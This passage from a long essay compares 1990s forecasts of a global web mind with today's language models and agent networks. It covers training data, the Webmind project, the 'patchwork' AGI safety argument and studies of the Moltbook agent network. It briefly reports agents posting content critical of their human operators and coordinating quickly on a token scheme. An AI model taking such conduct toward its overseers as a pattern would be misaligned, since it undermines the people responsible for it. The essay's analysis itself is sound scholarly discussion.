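Kelly's forecast was most accurate about images. In his 2005 article he wrote that people who posted and labelled pictures on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, were "teaching the Machine to give names to images". OpenAI's CLIP learned from labelled pictures in this way, and its data included a large public collection of Flickr photographs. But the learning happened in a separate network, which OpenAI trained on copies of the pictures and captions, whereas Kelly had expected the growing links between them to form a neural net themselves.

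Kelly also predicted that the same question would not always get the same answer, and that getting the most from the Machine would take intuition. Both are true of chatbots. Their answers vary mainly because the software picks each token partly at random from the likely ones, whereas Kelly expected the variation to come from the complexity of a planet-wide network. He claimed that brain cells "program themselves simply by being used" and so expected the web to do the same, which left no role in his forecast for the engineers who trained the models.

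In the late 1990s Goertzel wrote that people were creating "an artificially intelligent crystallization" of the collective patterns of the human mind. The phrase describes a language model unusually well for writing of that decade. A crystal is fixed, as a model's parameters are after training, but Goertzel did not intend this part of the comparison. He imagined a system running across tens of thousands of company networks that would continually take in people's questions and answers and reorganise itself.

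Google's engineers invited the American historian of technology George Dyson to their headquarters in October 2005, when the company had begun to scan library books and publishers were suing over it. In *Turing's Cathedral*, Dyson (2005) reported that one of his hosts told him afterwards, "We are scanning them to be read by an AI." Boing Boing (2005) quoted an article by Andrew Donoghue of ZDNet about a conference the next month, where someone asked a Google director, Jeff Levick, about the remark. The article's headline described Google as sidestepping the rumours.

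One unnamed engineer's remark does not establish what Google planned, and the scans were obviously useful for a book search engine. But books did become training material. In 2025 Harvard's library released nearly a million out-of-copyright volumes, about 242 billion tokens, that it had digitised with Google. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages for training. According to beSpacific, the American judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on purchased and digitised books was fair use.

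Dyson also explained why learning from examples might succeed where programming had failed. He wrote that it is easier to draw something that looks like a cat than to say what makes it look like one. He expected computers to get around this problem by searching a well-mapped web for existing answers. He thought a new kind of code, very simple at first, would then spread through the mapped network and interact directly with other code. Trained models find patterns that nobody can define, but they came from large, closely controlled programs.

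### Whether a trained model is other people's knowledge

Because its training text came from millions of people, a language model might count as a new form of collective human intelligence. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans defend a version of this view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They compare the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and reject the idea that the models are intelligent agents.

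Farrell and colleagues argue that a large model is a summary of human culture, much as a market price summarizes a vast number of facts about supply and demand, and government statistics summarize a population. People can act on a price without knowing the facts behind it. A model loses detail from its cultural material but lets people rearrange that material in new ways. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi (2025) wrote on his website that such models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

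The second part of the argument is that models lack the ability of people and other animals to act on the world, notice when their beliefs fail and revise them. Gopnik and her colleagues Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy had earlier asked children, adults and language models to choose an object for an unfamiliar purpose, such as drawing a circle without a compass. A ruler is the object most associated with drawing, but a round-bottomed teapot can be used to trace a circle. Children and adults chose suitable objects more reliably than most of the models did. Farrell and colleagues concluded from results like these that models pass on discoveries but do not make them, and that adding data and computing power would not change this.

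The evidence was fair for its time, but it came from models of about 2023 and is now out of date. OpenAI's models have since proved a conjecture that had stood for 35 years. The proof was not in anyone's training corpus, so retrieval is a poor description of how the models found it. The account in *Science* mentions reinforcement learning only from human ratings. Training on checkable tasks gives a model another source of correction, since a program passes or fails its tests regardless of what people have written about it. This is still a narrow kind of contact with the world, because a proof checker cannot show a model that a widely held medical belief is wrong.

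Other scholars accept that models are a cultural technology but disagree about what follows. Farrell describes several of their positions in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* and warns readers that he is close to one of them. Leif Weatherby argues in his book *Language Machines* that language is a system whose main properties do not depend on the world it describes or on what speakers intend. He does not consider a model's lack of contact with the world a defect, because the model generates culture itself. Ted Underwood, who starts from a similar view, hopes that models will let scholars map and compare whole genres and habits of thought, much as writing let people examine speech.

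Followers of the anthropologist Dan Sperber argue that people expect anything resembling speech to come from someone with something to say, and judge it as they would a person's words. People are used to catching liars, but a model's errors are often its most plausible guesses, which may seem more likely than the truth. If they are right, the habit of seeing agents everywhere could persuade people that a global mind exists whether or not it does.

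Farrell and Shalizi returned to the subject in their 2026 essay, tracing today's arguments about superintelligence to Vinge's 1993 talk and calling it a scandal that this "dream of the '90s" still shapes debate. Their summary of Vinge covers only machines that overtake humanity, but his favourite route to superhuman intelligence was intelligence amplification. A technology that gives each user access to what others have learned is a fairly good example of it.

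Farrell and colleagues are persuasive about where a trained model's knowledge comes from, but having many contributors does not make something a collective mind. The people whose pages went into a corpus did not work together on it, and most did not know about it. Unlike Foldit's players or Wikipedia's editors, they had no shared aim, and they usually learn nothing from the resulting model unless they use it. A trained model resembles H. G. Wells's encyclopedia more than Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's thinking layer, except that it can also work on problems its contributors left unsolved.

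### How long the web can supply the text

Training corpora cannot keep growing indefinitely on human writing alone. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and repeated use. They expected developers to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, gives a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

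DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of the central estimate. The largest corpora in the table roughly doubled between 2024 and 2026. At that pace, a corpus of DeepSeek's size would grow ninefold in a little over six years and reach the limit in 2032, the end of the forecast period. If the true stock is only 100 trillion tokens, it would reach the limit in just over three years. The calculation counts all of DeepSeek's corpus as public human text, which it probably is not, and the companies that disclose only a range may be closer to the limit.

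AI developers may lose access to text before they run out of it. Farrell and colleagues describe an old conflict between those who produce information, who want to be paid well for it, and those who distribute it, who want it cheaply. Many website owners have begun to restrict crawlers using robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site crawlers should avoid. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that in the year to April 2024, site owners restricted about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used corpus drawn from Common Crawl, and over a quarter of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers.

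The file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it. Anthropic told Stanford's researchers that its crawler follows these instructions and does not open pages that need a password. AI Accountability Lab notes that Reddit nevertheless sued the company in 2025, alleging that it took users' comments without permission. Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports a release of 2.61 billion pages, compared with 2.16 billion a year later. The drop is not good evidence that websites are blocking its crawler, because the organisation decides how much to collect and gives no reason for the change.

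More of the remaining text is now machine-generated. In 2025 the marketing company Graphite ran a detection program on 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl and classified about half of the recent ones as mainly AI-generated. Such programs make mistakes, but even a much lower share would matter to developers. DeepSeek, for example, filtered automatically generated pages out of its corpus.

Training models on text generated by other models can gradually reduce the variety of what they write. Suppose a model uses a certain expression once in every thousand sentences, and a second model learns only from a thousand of those sentences. The chance that the expression never appears in them is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If it doesn't, the second model has no example of it to pass on to a third. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this decline in 2024 by training several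 generations of models on the output of earlier ones. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then found that they could largely prevent it by keeping the original human text in the training data and adding each generation's output to it. Human writing from before 2022, which developers already have copies of, has therefore become more valuable.

Companies also produce machine-written text on purpose. Villalobos and colleagues list this synthetic data among the ways to get past the limited supply of human-written text, together with methods that learn more from each token. Microsoft drew about 40% of the training mixture for Phi-4, a small model released in December 2024, from synthetic data such as exercises and worked solutions. Unlike random web pages, synthetic data lets developers choose the subject and discard answers that fail a check. OpenAI lists synthetic data among the sources for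 GPT-6 Astra but doesn't give its share.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs even less human text. The clearest case is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself, then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Go has a fixed board and an undisputed winner, and most human work has neither. A model also has to succeed occasionally before rewards can improve it, and random guessing will almost never produce a working program or a valid proof. Developers get past this by starting with a model already trained on people's writing. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning only after training on its 32 to 33 trillion tokens.

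## Whether software agents could join into one mind

Developers now often set up AI models as agents, which pursue a task by using software tools in a series of steps. Large numbers of these agents can exchange messages over the internet. This has revived the 1990s idea that many programs on the network could combine into one intelligence. Ben Goertzel made the most ambitious attempt of that period to build such a system, at IntelliGenesis, which later became Webmind Inc.

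### A mind made of actors

Goertzel thought of a mind as a population of small programs, or actors, that change one another. *The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001) describes the main kinds. Nodes stood for things such as a text, a concept or a series of prices, and links stood for the relations between them. Wanderers moved from node to node and built new links. Stimuli carried attention along the links, so a node connected to important nodes became more important and received more processing time. The system deleted nodes that proved useless.

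Other processes reasoned about what the nodes contained. If the system held "birds fly" and "flying objects can fall", it could add "birds can fall" without any record of a bird falling. The system had about a hundred types of node and a dozen types of link, for language, prediction, goals and other functions. Goertzel expected general intelligence to emerge once all of them worked on the same network, because he thought most of an actor's intelligence lay in its relations with other actors.

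He planned to spread this mind across the internet. Clusters of powerful computers would each run a mind, and a companion program called Webworld would send slow background work to home computers, much as SETI@home did. In the first phase, AI systems acting for websites, companies and governments would interact so closely that any part of the internet would be easiest to explain by referring to the whole. In 2001 he expected this to happen within ten years. In the second phase, the web mind would absorb people too, as more of their conversations and thoughts passed through it. He regarded both phases as metasystem transitions of the kind Valentin Turchin had described.

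Goertzel warned in an earlier essay, *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, that "just any population of intelligent agents" would not form a mind. He compared expecting it to do so to connecting pieces of brain tissue at random and hoping for a working cortex. He avoided the main mistake of the argument from numbers, but his version needs someone to supply the right organisation.

### Why Webmind failed

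A week after the company closed, Goertzel (2001) told its story in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*. His first prototype, in 1994, did little except use up the computer's memory. With investors' money, the company grew to 130 people, 60 of them in Brazil, and wrote more than 750,000 lines of code. At the start of 2001, version 0.5 ran all the main parts together for the first time, with millions of nodes and billions of links. But it was hundreds of times too slow for the team to start teaching it. Its behaviour also depended on hundreds of interacting settings, and the system was too slow for the team to run enough experiments to find good values.

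Meanwhile Webmind Inc. sold simpler products, including a program that sorted documents by subject and one that predicted financial markets from the news. It found few customers, and after the dot-com crash many who had shown interest stopped buying software. Then an overseas media company withdrew a promised investment after eight months of negotiation. In a notice saying it expected to go bankrupt, Webmind said the investor had pulled out while arranging to wire the money.

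Goertzel blamed bad luck, poor marketing and the lack of a product that was easy to sell, and wished he had raised five years' funding at the start. The crash explains why the company closed when it did, but the engine was not working as a mind by then. Goertzel acknowledged that it was too inefficient for the team to test all its processes in realistic situations or in interesting combinations. The team therefore never properly tested his main claim, that intelligence would emerge when the parts worked together.

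The Webmind team first tried to make the system learn language by finding patterns in texts. This worked badly, so they turned to rules written by linguists. Language models later succeeded at learning language from text, using far more of it and a single network instead of Webmind's hundred kinds of actor.

### General ability from limited agents

Goertzel kept trying to join programs together. In 2017 he helped found SingularityNET, an online marketplace where AI programs can buy services from one another. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites a later paper he co-wrote as one precedent for its own argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system able to do any task that people routinely do. Safety researchers mostly assume that one developer will build AGI as a single system. Tomašev and his colleagues at Google DeepMind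 argue that it might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them generally intelligent, that pass tasks to whichever agent can do them best.

Their example is a report on a company's finances. One agent plans the work and asks a second to search for news and official filings, a third to extract revenue and profit from them, and a fourth to write and run code that analyses the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

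The economic argument is that the most capable models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for software that directs work between them. Shared standards, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, make it easier for agents to find and use one another's skills. Agents can also exchange information faster than human staff can, and their owners can copy them.

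The example is weak because its four agents differ mainly in their tools. A single agent with a search engine, a document reader and the ability to run code could write the same report, and many agents now have all three. Tomašev and colleagues also relied on the uneven abilities of 2025 models, most of which could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. Leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A patchwork of agents adds less as single systems become more general.

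Tomašev and colleagues answer part of this objection in advance. They expect specialised models to be slightly cheaper than the best models, even if the best models become much cheaper. That is a good reason to expect a market in agents. But if a very capable model delegates tasks to cheaper ones to save money, the general ability was already in that one model.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse. People may supply some of the missing skills, and a group that includes human experts can do almost anything people can, which would make the claim trivial. The researchers would still count such a group as a patchwork, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs. There might also be no clear moment when a patchwork emerges, so they suggest watching for networks that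 routinely solve problems, across many fields, that no member can solve alone.

### The case for a social explosion

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas reject the idea of a single machine mind improving itself until it far surpasses everyone. They cite Vernor Vinge's 1993 talk for that idea, though it was only one of the four routes to superhuman intelligence he described. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of joining minds together. Primates' intelligence grew with the size of their groups, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy he served, but he was part of a system more capable than he was.

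They also find social behaviour inside single models. In earlier work, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps often resembled a conversation between people with different views who questioned and corrected one another. Although training rewarded only correct answers, it made these conversational passages more common. When the researchers strengthened them, the models did better on hard problems.

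From this they predict that eight billion people will interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. An agent with a hard problem would make copies of itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. The copies could do the same. Intelligence would grow "like a city", and they cite an 1857 essay by Herbert Spencer for the comparison.

The historical argument has a gap. Human brains have changed little since writing began, so any large gain since then had to come from better tools and cooperation. AI developers do not face that limit, because they can make a single model larger or train it for longer. Vinge made a similar point about networks in 2010.

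The evidence from reasoning models may even count against the conclusion, because if one model can produce a useful debate by itself, developers can get some of the benefits of a group without connecting separate agents. Evans and colleagues also write that the intelligence explosion "is already here", but they use the term to cover a model's reasoning, an office worker with a chatbot and a group of agents. The term is so broad that their claim is as hard to test as Gregory Stock's about his global organism.

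### Two million accounts

Evans and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an "embryonic" glimpse of what they expect. It opened on 28 January 2026. According to *Autoreflection* (2026), an agent belonging to the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht ostensibly wrote the site's code. Agents post, comment and vote there while people watch. The site soon had more than two million registered agents, though only about 121,000 had posted by early March.

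Moltbook became famous for strange episodes. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) summarises a study by Yee and Sharma that recorded a lobster-themed religion, a manifesto and discussions critical of the agents' human operators. But people could tell their agents what to post. An agent left alone tends to post at regular intervals, so Ning Li examined the timing of posts and found that none of the best-known episodes had begun with a clearly autonomous agent.

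Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether the agents influenced one another. They turned each post into a list of numbers that represented its meaning, so they could measure the distance between posts. For every ten posts by an agent, they picked out the most and least popular three, then looked at the agent's next ten posts and calculated

net progress = increase in distance from the unpopular posts − increase in distance from the popular posts.

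If an agent's next posts were 0.05 further from its unpopular ones and 0.03 closer to its popular ones, its net progress would be 0.05 + 0.03, or 0.08. An agent that learned from votes should usually make positive net progress, but the actual values centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post also had no measurable effect on what an agent wrote afterwards.

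No lasting leaders appeared either. Li and colleagues used Google's PageRank method to find the most influential agents each day, and the top agents kept changing. They also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend notable users or posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received recommendations of accounts or posts that existed.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. More than 91% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human networks, and about 65% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post above them.

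Zerhoudi and colleagues traced much of this to the site's instructions. A typical agent downloaded a checklist from Moltbook about every 30 minutes and carried it out. When the site changed a firm limit, such as how often agents could post, their behaviour changed at once. Agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until the site made voting a step in the checklist. The main influence on the agents was therefore a central file that people could edit, which is close to the opposite of a network organising itself.

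Some evidence, however, suggests that agents can adapt to feedback and coordinate. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that agents shifted towards the kinds of post that won votes, contrary to what Li and colleagues found. Li and colleagues also saw a scheme for creating digital tokens spread quickly to thousands of posts, and concluded that agents can coordinate fast when there is an incentive. Yee and Sharma found that 6.7% of attempts at cooperative tasks succeeded. *Governance by Design* (2026) treats this as real but weak coordination, and suggests that agents could begin to support institutions at a success rate of 25%.

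Agents can form shared conventions in some conditions. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues repeatedly paired agents at random and asked each to choose a name from a list. The agents scored points if their choices matched, and they could see the results of their own recent rounds. Whole groups settled on one name even though no agent could see the group. Moltbook offered no such reward for agreement. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that its agents kept no memory between sessions, but Li and colleagues list memory among the platform's features. A site whose agents have memories and reasons to cooperate might produce different results.

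### When a team beats one agent

Companies mostly use groups of agents to get work done, and comparisons of this use are more controlled. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four types of team in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. The single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and amount of computing. The changes below are relative, so a gain of 80.8% would raise a score of 30% to about 54%.

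| Task | Team's result compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 80.8% better with a central coordinator |
| Searching the web | 9.2% better when agents exchanged messages directly |
| Planning a sequence of steps in a game | 39% to 70% worse, depending on the type of team |

Financial analysis splits into parts that agents can work on separately. Each step in the planning task depends on earlier ones, so agents that had seen only part of the history interfered with one another. By Kim and colleagues' measure, errors multiplied about 17 times when agents worked independently, but only about four times when a central agent checked their work.

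Once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding others tended to make the results worse. This is a problem for the patchwork argument because it suggests that teams lose their advantage on a task as individual models improve, though they may regain it on harder tasks. The formula Kim and colleagues fitted to their results explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, but it correctly predicted the best type of organisation for 87% of the cases held back to test it.

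In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), Tran and Kiela gave a theoretical reason to prefer one agent to a team. A summary that one agent sends another cannot contain more information about the answer than the original material, and it often contains less. They compared single agents with teams on questions that require several linked facts. With the same amount of text to reason in, a single agent did as well as the teams or better, unless it had trouble using all the material it was given.

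That exception matters because, as *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out, the proofs favouring one agent assume its accuracy does not fall as its working material grows. If accuracy does fall, splitting the work into short jobs for fresh agents can give better results, despite the information lost between them. In 2025, for example, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disc version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a task of about a million steps, without a mistake. They gave each move to separate agents and had them vote.

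Some arithmetic explains why voting works. An agent that is right 99% of the time will make a mistake about every hundred moves. Suppose instead that agents vote on each move until one answer leads by four votes. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of a wrong move is at most about

(0.01 / 0.99)⁴ ≈ 1 in 100 million,

which leaves about a 1% chance of any mistake in a million moves. But if all the agents tend to make the same mistake, extra votes do not help. This is a serious limit for a network in which many agents are copies of a few models. The researchers had also told the agents how to solve the puzzle, so the team carried out a known method very reliably and did not have to find one.

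### A different subject

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a team built to do one job is not a society, because members of a society have aims of their own that can conflict with the group's. Their definition also requires shared rules, independent decisions, and a large population whose members interact over time, and they think no existing system fully meets all these conditions. Agents that write software together as a team serve one goal, so "the system itself remains the minimal unit of independent action".

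By that reasoning, a managed team of agents is closer to a single mind than Moltbook is, because its agents act together for one purpose. But the people in charge set that purpose, and the team can disband when the job is done. On Moltbook, nobody assigned the agents a common project, and they did not develop one. Goertzel forecast a web mind with both the unity of a team and the independence of an open network.

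The newer arguments therefore mostly address different questions from the old forecast. Evans and colleagues expect a crowded society of people and agents and deny that it will become one "meta-mind". Tomašev and colleagues mainly ask whether a group could have general ability, which a market could have without aims or awareness of its own. The nodes are also different. Goertzel hoped to use the spare power of millions of computers, whereas a typical agent on someone's laptop uses the internet to send questions to a model in a company's data centre and receive the answers.

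Tomašev and colleagues allow for something closer to the 1990s idea. They think a patchwork of agents could form without a central coordinator, and suggest looking for stable groups that exchange a lot of information and act as lasting "intelligence cores". Strong evidence would be a group of agents with different owners that formed without instructions, kept a common memory and purpose, and regularly solved problems that the best single model could not.
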